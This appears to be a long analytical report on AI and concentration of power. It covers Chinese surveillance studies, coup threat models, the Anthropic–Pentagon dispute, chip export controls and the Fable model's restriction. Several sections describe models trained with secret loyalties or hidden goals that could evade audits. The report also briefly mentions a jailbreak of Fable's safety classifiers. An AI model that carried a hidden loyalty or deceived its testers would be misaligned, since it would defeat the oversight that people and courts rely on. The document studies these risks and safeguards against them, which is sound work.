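The most careful measurements of AI's political effects concern facial recognition, an earlier generation of the technology that matches faces on camera to identity records but cannot read or write. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. It compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, and measured unrest and purchases in standard deviations, which show how far values typically lie from the average. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its police bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

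Testing whether the AI then reduced unrest was harder, because troubled places buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. An algorithm picked out local conditions, such as thunder, that predicted unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers could then check whether the same conditions produced less unrest where the police already had more AI. In their first version, the result was

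unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × (weather × police AI) + other terms,

with every quantity in standard deviations. In a prefecture with average police AI, one standard deviation of weather that favours protest adds 0.92 of unrest. With one standard deviation more AI it adds 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought cameras along with the AI, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no clear effect. Nor did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which counts against the explanation that well-run prefectures simply buy more technology.

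Police forces that bought the AI also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. Their contracts funded innovation that could improve the tools of repression. Within two years of its first police contract in a recently restive prefecture, a firm had produced about ten more software products, a rise of 49 per cent, and the chance that it would start exporting tripled.

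The central estimate of a quarter is less certain than it sounds. In two of the four versions, it was significant only at the 10 per cent level rather than the usual 5 per cent. The police chose where to install AI, so its placement, unlike the weather, was not random. The count of unrest comes from news reports, which censors can affect, although the results were similar for types of unrest that differ in political sensitivity. The study gives good reason to think that AI helps a dictatorship contain local protest. It does not measure splits among the leadership, and Beraja and colleagues do not regard AI as the main source of China's stability.

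### Language models in censorship and policing

Ryan and colleagues examined newer systems through government tenders, company filings, job advertisements and tests of Chinese models. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, paid for the work. They found that AI now does much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. More than 100 job advertisements showed that companies still want human censors to catch satire, coded language and changes in what is politically sensitive. Human censors also check material in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Commercial developers have little reason to build good models for such small markets, so the state is supporting their development, with the stated purpose of monitoring what people say.

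Chinese law requires companies to censor their own users, which has created a market for cheap censorship tools. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell theirs to smaller firms. AI developers must also censor their models, and a new national standard requires them to test each one with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk.

AI has also spread through China's justice system. Eighty-nine judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using a language model from the company iFlyTek by October 2024. Two academics with inside access to an older iFlyTek system in Shanghai found that its advice on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Anhui province reported that an AI system had cut the time prosecutors need to review a case by 50 to 70 per cent. Prison authorities in Fujian said they were using DeepSeek's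 model to predict inmates' behaviour from their communications, family background and risk reports.

China's courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, a conviction rate of 99.7 per cent, so AI can hardly make conviction more certain. Ryan and colleagues conclude that in the courts AI has so far increased existing dangers rather than created new ones. Their evidence shows that agencies have bought and installed AI systems, but nobody has yet measured how language models affect dissent, as Beraja and colleagues did for facial recognition. There is good evidence that AI helps dictators today, but only in the sense that it makes repression cheaper and faster.

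### What could still weaken the ruler

Fear makes people hide their opinions, and officials send good news upwards. The more a ruler frightens people, the less he knows about who really supports him, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI could worsen this problem, because a system trained on censored text and false reports reproduces the regime's assumptions. In Xinjiang, early versions of a police platform wrongly marked some people as high-risk, according to Ryan and colleagues, and officers had orders to follow it without question.

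Even with good data, a system for detecting plotters can flag far more innocent people than plotters, because serious plotters are rare. Suppose that 100 people in a million are plotting, and that a system catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 99 plotters and 9,999 innocent people. A police state may accept that many mistakes among ordinary citizens. Mistakes among its own generals and officials are more dangerous, because a backer who expects to be purged anyway has less to lose by joining a challenger.

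AI may also ease the information problem, because people can lie about their opinions more easily than they can hide where they go and whom they meet. A government can also tolerate some honest reporting. Beraja and colleagues cite an argument that Beijing learns from news of local unrest what local officials would rather hide. And a regime needs less information to survive than to govern well. North Korea's rulers survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Bad information is therefore more likely to damage a country's prosperity than to bring down its dictator, unless it leads him into a war he loses.

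Opponents of a dictatorship can use AI too. Beraja and colleagues cite research which found that mobile internet and social media helped protest movements in many countries. An open-weight model on a private computer can translate banned texts or help write software without leaving a record with any provider. Hadshar adds in *Extreme power concentration* that wide access to capable models could make people more equal and governments more transparent. But a dissident with the same model as the police still lacks their cameras, identity records and prisons. Equal access to models would help most where the state's other advantages are small, which is rarely the case in an established dictatorship.

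A ruler who relies on AI must also trust the people who build it. Hadshar warns of secret loyalties, in which a system appears to serve its owner while advancing the aims of whoever trained it. A dictator who swapped a thousand officers for a few engineers could find the engineers just as dangerous and harder to replace. Rival teams could check each other's work, but tests might miss a well-hidden loyalty. Most dictatorships cannot build frontier systems and would have to rely on a foreign supplier that could cut them off, or on open-weight models whose training they did not control. This dependence would shrink as developers learned to make AI follow instructions reliably, so progress on a central problem of AI safety could also help dictators.

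### Could a regime become permanent?

Authoritarian lock-in would require far more than a fall in protests. Suppose a dictatorship has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year. Its chance of surviving *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below one half after about 14 years. If AI cut the yearly risk by a quarter, this would take about 18 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the risk would have to fall below 0.07 per cent a year, about a seventieth of the original risk. Facial recognition reduced the effect of certain weather on local unrest by a quarter, but nobody knows how much that reduction helps a regime survive.

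Dictatorships are in most danger at certain moments, above all when a ruler dies. Caplan's argument about totalitarianism, rule that tries to control the whole of life, centres on this problem. In extracts from a book chapter published on Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than 13 years, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died.

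Caplan asks whether the end of past totalitarian regimes was inevitable or lucky. To last, a totalitarian state needs successors who still believe in the system. While freer countries exist, the state must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, but what those leaders learn may destroy their belief. He therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and any move towards world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison.

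Stead and Hobbs suggest that values built into AI systems could persist after the leader who chose them has died. A state might also keep up with its rivals while isolating its elite if AI did its research at home. Either approach would work indefinitely only if nobody could alter the AI's instructions. Machines would have to maintain the data centres and replace worn-out chips, and the system would have to cope with events its founder did not foresee. Other states would also have to be unable or unwilling to overthrow the regime, a condition that nuclear-armed regimes already come close to meeting.

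In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and the figure covers every cause, not only AI. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours sees some chance that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons will soon make such stability achievable, but considers it less likely than some other global catastrophes.

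The proposed way AI could make dictatorships permanent is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it because the systems it requires do not exist. The possible harm is large enough to justify precautions, but Caplan warns that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could create the conditions for worldwide tyranny. The same objection would apply to an AI agreement that gave one body control over everyone's systems.

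### Whether dictatorship spreads with the technology

A dictatorship can strengthen other dictatorships by selling them AI surveillance tools. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals for facial-recognition and related AI made between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. One Chinese deal was Huawei's 2015 "Safe City" project in Laos.

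Mature democracies accounted for about half of the Chinese firms' deals. To find out whether politics influenced the sales, Beraja and colleagues compared them with China's exports of other advanced technologies, such as robots. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and democracies with weak institutions, taken together, than that comparison would predict. American exports showed no such pattern. The data come largely from company announcements, and American firms may not announce sales to dictators, but similar comparisons that left out the United States gave much the same results.

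These governments were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest. Mature democracies did not show this pattern, and neither did imports of other advanced technology. Elections also became less fair around the time of the purchases. Unrest probably prompted some of the buying, since imports had not been rising beforehand. It is much less clear that the technology damaged the elections, because a government that is becoming more repressive may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time.

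The data therefore support the claim that China's exports help other governments control their people, but not the claim that they let Beijing rule those countries. A buyer may depend on its Chinese supplier for repairs and updates, but it chooses its own targets. China's own reach across borders is narrower and mainly affects particular groups. According to Ryan and colleagues, China wants to use its minority-language monitoring on Uyghurs, Tibetans and others in countries along the Belt and Road, its network of foreign infrastructure projects.

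## Concentration of power in companies and elected governments

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it at Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They worry most about heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officers. If they are right, the danger is not limited to existing dictatorships, and it remains even though the strongest frontier systems belong to American companies operating under an elected government.

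The argument is about AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Nobody has yet built a system that can do all of this.

### Why coups need other people

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups. In a military coup, officers take over suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, an elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes checks on executive power one by one. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before it became authoritarian in this way. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Davidson thinks mature democracies have looked less secure against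 executive coups in recent years.

Plotters can seize power without controlling most of the army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups by soldiers' expectations about who will win. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most will go along with whoever seems certain to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and a few important buildings, and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, other soldiers go along with them and the coup succeeds. Davidson thinks control of 10 per cent of an automated force could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis.

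### How AI could replace them

A head of state or senior officer could do without willing soldiers if the armed forces used AI systems that obeyed one person. As it would in a dictatorship, this would leave nobody to refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. AI systems could become this obedient without anyone plotting it. Forethought describes a military that buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. Because the head of state is the lawful commander, requiring the robots to obey sounds reasonable. Davidson adds that current American law might well allow the military to program its robots simply to follow the president.

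The head of an AI company has no authority over an army, but could build hidden loyalties into the models that the army buys. If AI systems had taken over the company's research, the chief executive could tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, one of which might eventually design or control weapons. In this scenario, neither inspection before purchase nor the chief executive's colleagues catch the tampering. An official, an employee or a foreign spy could try the same thing, though Forethought considers company leaders the greatest risk.

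Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it. The deception is still basic and easy to discover, and putting it into a major model unnoticed would be very difficult because the work involves so many people. Detection methods will also improve. Hidden loyalties become a serious danger mainly if one company's AI is much more capable than the AI its auditors use, or if the auditors cannot see the training data.

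Exclusive access to advanced AI would help a company head, a senior official or a small group of officers gain power. At present, many employees of AI companies can use versions with few safeguards, and the public gets a restricted version some months later. Companies will probably let fewer employees use their models as the models become more dangerous, and they will need fewer human researchers once AI does the research. A chief executive or president could still demand unrestricted, unmonitored use. That person could then direct millions of copies to find flaws in military software, design weapons or plan a political campaign, while opponents had nothing comparable. Secrecy would also become easier, because raising a private army takes many people over a long time, any of whom might report it, while automated factories would employ few people who could.

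### What power an AI company has

Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. A company can have a great deal of power in markets but very little against a state. A company with market power can set prices and terms because its customers have few alternatives. One with political influence can shape decisions that others still make. One with the capacity to seize power could override the government and make the result last.

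Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one example. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the most any company had ever raised in a listing. It has some market power because few firms build models as good, but customers can turn to OpenAI or Google. It also has political influence, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, campaigns for AI regulation and officials want its products. It has no capacity to seize power because it has no armed force, rents most of its compute from larger companies, and depends on police and courts like any other business.

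Forethought imagines a company gaining that capacity by automating its staff's work, earning trillions of dollars and building factories full of general-purpose robots. If the government tried to break it up, the company could switch the factories to making weapons. The government would have many chances to notice the factories before the robots were ready. The company could take a shorter route if the government came to depend on its models for weapons and intelligence. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who would set the rules for models used in this way.

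### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

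Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better product might make the supplier's warning about reliability unnecessary, but the point about surveillance was also a political judgement about what a government should be able to do.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even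 business unrelated to the military. No American company had publicly received this designation before, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

The government did not consistently treat Anthropic as dangerous. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity.

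### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. The government had also retreated from its claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. Once a model runs on military systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it.

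The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas applied a law that covers "any person" who may "manipulate" how a product works. He held that Anthropic does this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives do not matter. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as having no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The majority also found that Anthropic lost its place because it refused a contract term, not because of its public criticism.

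Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the same list. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, under the majority's reading, a software firm might count as a risk because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who does not pay.

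Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant the request because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael repeated on television on 20 November that Anthropic was a risk. He complained that its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a broader list than the two prohibitions both courts described.

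### Who is the unaccountable power?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Nobody elected Amodei, and voters cannot remove him. If the software will not act during an operation, the commander has lost control to somebody outside the chain of command. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

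Anthropic can describe the government in much the same way. Officials wanted a system that would do whatever they considered lawful, in areas where the law is old and much of the activity is secret. When Anthropic refused, they tried to cut it off from customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. Henderson warned that future contractors would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

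The two courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce the restrictions in its military contracts. Lin wrote that they were only promises, which the company had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas wrote that it was "willing and able" to enforce them through training. Both can be right, because Anthropic cannot change a model after delivering it but decides how to train the next one. The department tests each new model before using it. Those tests should reveal an open refusal, but a hidden loyalty of the kind Forethought fears would be much harder to find.

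Neither side wanted quite what Forethought warns about. A model available for all lawful uses is still limited by law, so it is not loyal to one leader, and Anthropic made its restrictions public. But the department's terms would have removed one possible source of refusal, and Anthropic's terms left a private company to decide when to refuse. Congress could settle the question by writing its own rules for autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, which would bind every supplier and president until a later Congress changed them.

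### Whether existing limits are enough

Competition among AI companies is the most obvious limit on their power. Forethought recommends that militaries buy from several companies, which makes it harder for any one of them to subvert a military. But competition can also weaken a company's ability to restrain a government. Forethought had hoped that restrictions in government contracts would be a durable safeguard, since a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. Hegseth got around Anthropic's restrictions. He told the company that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

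Courts gave Anthropic partial protection. Judge Lin blocked one designation within a month and struck it down after six months. In April, while the United States was at war, the appeals court refused to suspend the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military obtains vital technology during a conflict. Judges are likely to show the same caution in the emergencies that would make it easiest for a leader to rush AI into the armed forces.

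Legislatures and voters can correct abuses that the courts leave alone, but only if they find out about them. President Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work and to handle those requests with it, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. All these limits also depend on people to carry out decisions. A court cannot enforce an order if officials ignore it and the forces that could compel them are loyal to someone else. Existing limits therefore protect much better against a coup with today's AI than against one with an automated army.

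### Sharing capability without arming attackers

If exclusive access to use is dangerous, the natural remedy is to give more people access. The objection is that terrorists and hostile states would benefit too. Forethought therefore proposes different arrangements for different capabilities:

| Capability | Who should be able to use it |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
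| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, and others later |
| AI research | The company's employees and its auditors |
| Strategy | The public where possible; otherwise company boards, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

In April 2026, Anthropic briefed several government agencies on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use the model, and offered it for defensive work. But the company chose who would get access, so the arrangement did not limit its power.

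The danger of sharing depends heavily on what people share. Suppose that three overseers each have a 5 per cent chance of abusing a capability or letting it leak, and that their failures are independent. If each has a copy of the weights, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent,

nearly three times the risk with a single holder. If the model instead runs on guarded servers and accepts a dangerous request only when all three approve, abuse requires all three to fail:

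0.05³ = 1 in 8,000.

Shared control over use can therefore reduce the risk of a coup without creating more opportunities for theft. The figure of 1 in 8,000 depends on the overseers being independent, and three officials are not independent if the same president can dismiss them all. Joint approval also takes time, so military leaders would press for exceptions in a crisis.

Forethought also wants outside auditors to examine models and training data for hidden loyalties, and different teams to control different stages of development. A determined president or chief executive could remove some of these protections. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar answer that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared, so safeguards that prevent the opportunity would stop most attempts. That is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence for it. They also admit that they are quite unsure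 which rules would work best.

### Whether a government should take over

A government could end the dispute over company power by merging frontier development into one public project. Forethought accepts that this might reduce racing between companies, fund more safety work and protect the weights from foreign spies. But no independent developer would then be capable enough to check the project's models. If those models contained a hidden loyalty or a security flaw, every ministry and military unit that used them would be exposed to it. With no competitors, the project would also have less reason to let anyone else use its best systems.

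Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore oppose a single project unless other dangers make it necessary. If a government starts one anyway, they want several companies to sell access to its models, and legislators, courts and preferably allied governments to oversee the project. Allies would have similar reasons to worry about an international project under American control.

### What this means for premise 3

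Premise 3 is that some of the actors who control frontier systems would use them to rule unchecked. The evidence is strongest for dictatorships, which already rule that way. No AI company has tried to seize a state, and an elected leader who wanted to would still need thousands of people to cooperate. With equally good AI, a dictatorship is more likely to abuse it than a company or an elected government. But the United States has the better AI, and Forethought argues that whoever staged a coup in the leading country might go on to dominate the others. The risk of abuse there could therefore matter as much as the risk elsewhere, even if abuse is less likely.

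Keeping AI from dictatorships would not help prevent a coup in a country that kept its access. Such a rule would also need administrators to decide which governments qualified, who could buy chips and who could use the most capable models. Those administrators could easily end up with the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. If premise 3 justifies restricting dictatorships, it also justifies letting independent auditors test the administrators' systems and giving someone they cannot dismiss the authority to overrule them.

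## How access to chips, model weights and model use is controlled

Officials in the US Commerce Department and managers at a few companies currently make most of the decisions about access. The department licenses exports of AI chips, while the companies decide whether to publish their models' weights and whom to serve. Premise 4 of the argument for coordination is true only if these controls work against people with strong reasons to evade them.

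### Why few companies can make AI chips

An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which supply the data. The die is a piece of silicon no larger than about 850 square millimetres. TSMC makes nearly all the logic dies, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the memory. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these, and it does not ship them to China.

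A newcomer with enough money would still struggle with defects. A single flaw can ruin a die, so if flaws fall at random with density *D*, the share of working dies of area *A* is

yield = e^(−D × A).

Doubling a die's area squares the yield, so a factory that gets half of its small dies right will get only a quarter right at twice the size. Manufacturers reduce the defect density, *D*, through years of practice. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that China's main chip foundry, SMIC, has a yield of 26 per cent on its 7-nanometre process, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC, so SMIC must print nearly four dies for each one it can sell. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process fits half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

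The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to these foreign suppliers by requiring a US licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea use American machines, so the US government can restrict what they sell to China. The Netherlands and Japan have their own controls.

### From the 2022 controls to the rule on data centres

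In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, cited China's military use of such chips. A year later BIS tightened the limits and also required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment to the controls (Covington 2024).

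The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Companies and allied governments objected, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

US policy on chip sales to China has changed direction more than once. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 limits, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's purchases of it at almost $18 billion. The Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for some faster chips, including Nvidia's H200, whose peak speed is more than six times the H20's, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies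 on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the president also put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of such chips meant for customers outside the United States. The tariff meant the government could earn money from sales it had previously forbidden.

China did not take up the offer. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Beijing has in effect blocked H200 imports so that its companies buy Chinese chips. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

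Until that month, a Chinese company could usually rent the chips that it could not buy. BIS changed this with a rule it released on 16 November and put into force three days later. Under the rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo more than a certain amount of compute. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 this gives

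TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

so the limit equals about 760 H100s. That is enough to run a model for many customers but far too little to train a frontier system.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the provisions against evasion. Sites that pool their computing count as one data centre. The provisions also cover a customer from a third country that trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Chips used only to recommend products or content to users are exempt.

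BIS also introduced licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rules aim to keep chips from American adversaries and from places where smugglers operate, rather than from authoritarian states in general. Brazil is a democracy, while the United Arab Emirates, which is not, can receive chips without a licence in deals between preapproved companies.

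### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents has a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, and Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 per cent. It combined two estimates, one based on chips that went missing from legal supply chains and one based on the number of dealers in China and their sales.

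Some suspected smuggling operations are large. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling.

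Renting compute remotely has been at least as important as smuggling chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, Hindustan Times reports. Epoch AI put the smuggled share higher, at about a third, but it counted only compute inside China. ChinaTalk estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents including rented capacity. Epoch's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are just under a quarter of that total, which roughly agrees with the Institute's estimate.

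Together, renting and smuggling have supplied more than two-fifths of China's compute. The November rule covers rented compute, but its effect depends on whether exporters can identify a data centre's customers. A Chinese analyst quoted by Hindustan Times expects middlemen to lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Controlling smuggling requires customs enforcement and prosecution, or perhaps devices that report a chip's location.

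### Secret weights and published weights

Copying a model's weights is much easier than smuggling chips. A model with a trillion one-byte weights is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. A thief inside the network could send it out over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Developers can slow this down by capping the rate at which data leaves the servers. At one megabit per second, the same transfer would take three months, which gives security staff time to notice. Developers can also encrypt the file and limit how many employees can access it, but none of these measures helps once the weights have been stolen.

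The secrecy of model weights now depends mainly on the developers' own security, and the law adds little protection. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The November 2026 rule removed that control, which BIS had never enforced, but the Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model.

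Open-weight models limit what secrecy can achieve. Once a Chinese developer publishes a model as good as a secret American one, the capability is available to others even if the American company keeps its own weights secure. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about three to ten months, depending on the estimate, so withholding a dangerous ability delays others' access by roughly that long, or less if open models are unusually strong in that area.

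Users of open-weight models still need chips, but not many. A server with eight H200s, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can hold a trillion-weight model. Controls that block purchases of tens of thousands of chips will do little to stop a police department or a criminal group from getting eight. The controls matter much more to a developer that wants to train a new model or run a million copies of an existing one.

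### How companies restrict use

A developer that keeps its model weights private can choose its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, wherever the customer is based. Developers enforce these bans by checking internet addresses, phone numbers, payment details and, for businesses, ownership records. A user can get around the simpler checks by connecting through another country, or can buy access from a reseller whose account looks legitimate.

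Chinese developers have a particular reason to do so, because they can train on the answers, a technique called distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records its replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like, though the developer still needs compute and does not obtain the stronger model's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so a single account may not have looked suspicious.

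People in Washington told Qian that they wanted measures against distillation as well as stricter export controls. Developers can look for coordinated accounts that ask similar questions. They can also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. A model is also harder to distill if only a few trusted customers can use it. It is unknown how much distillation has helped Chinese models, because the accused companies also do their own research.

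In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, as Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The partners have roughly as long as it takes open-weight models to catch up.

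In June Anthropic released a successor in two versions built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable's conversations and block requests that look like help with an attack. Because attackers and defenders often ask the same questions, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak, or bypass of the safeguards, might therefore let through only some of these requests, or in the worst case everything the classifiers were meant to stop.

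### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable, and officials had not objected. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration that night or the next morning.

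On Friday at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to the company's side. Officials failed to persuade it, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive that barred every foreign national from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, because American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, known as a deemed export, even when nothing crosses a border.

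Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access to Fable for everyone, including Americans. National Law Review (2026) calls the episode the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

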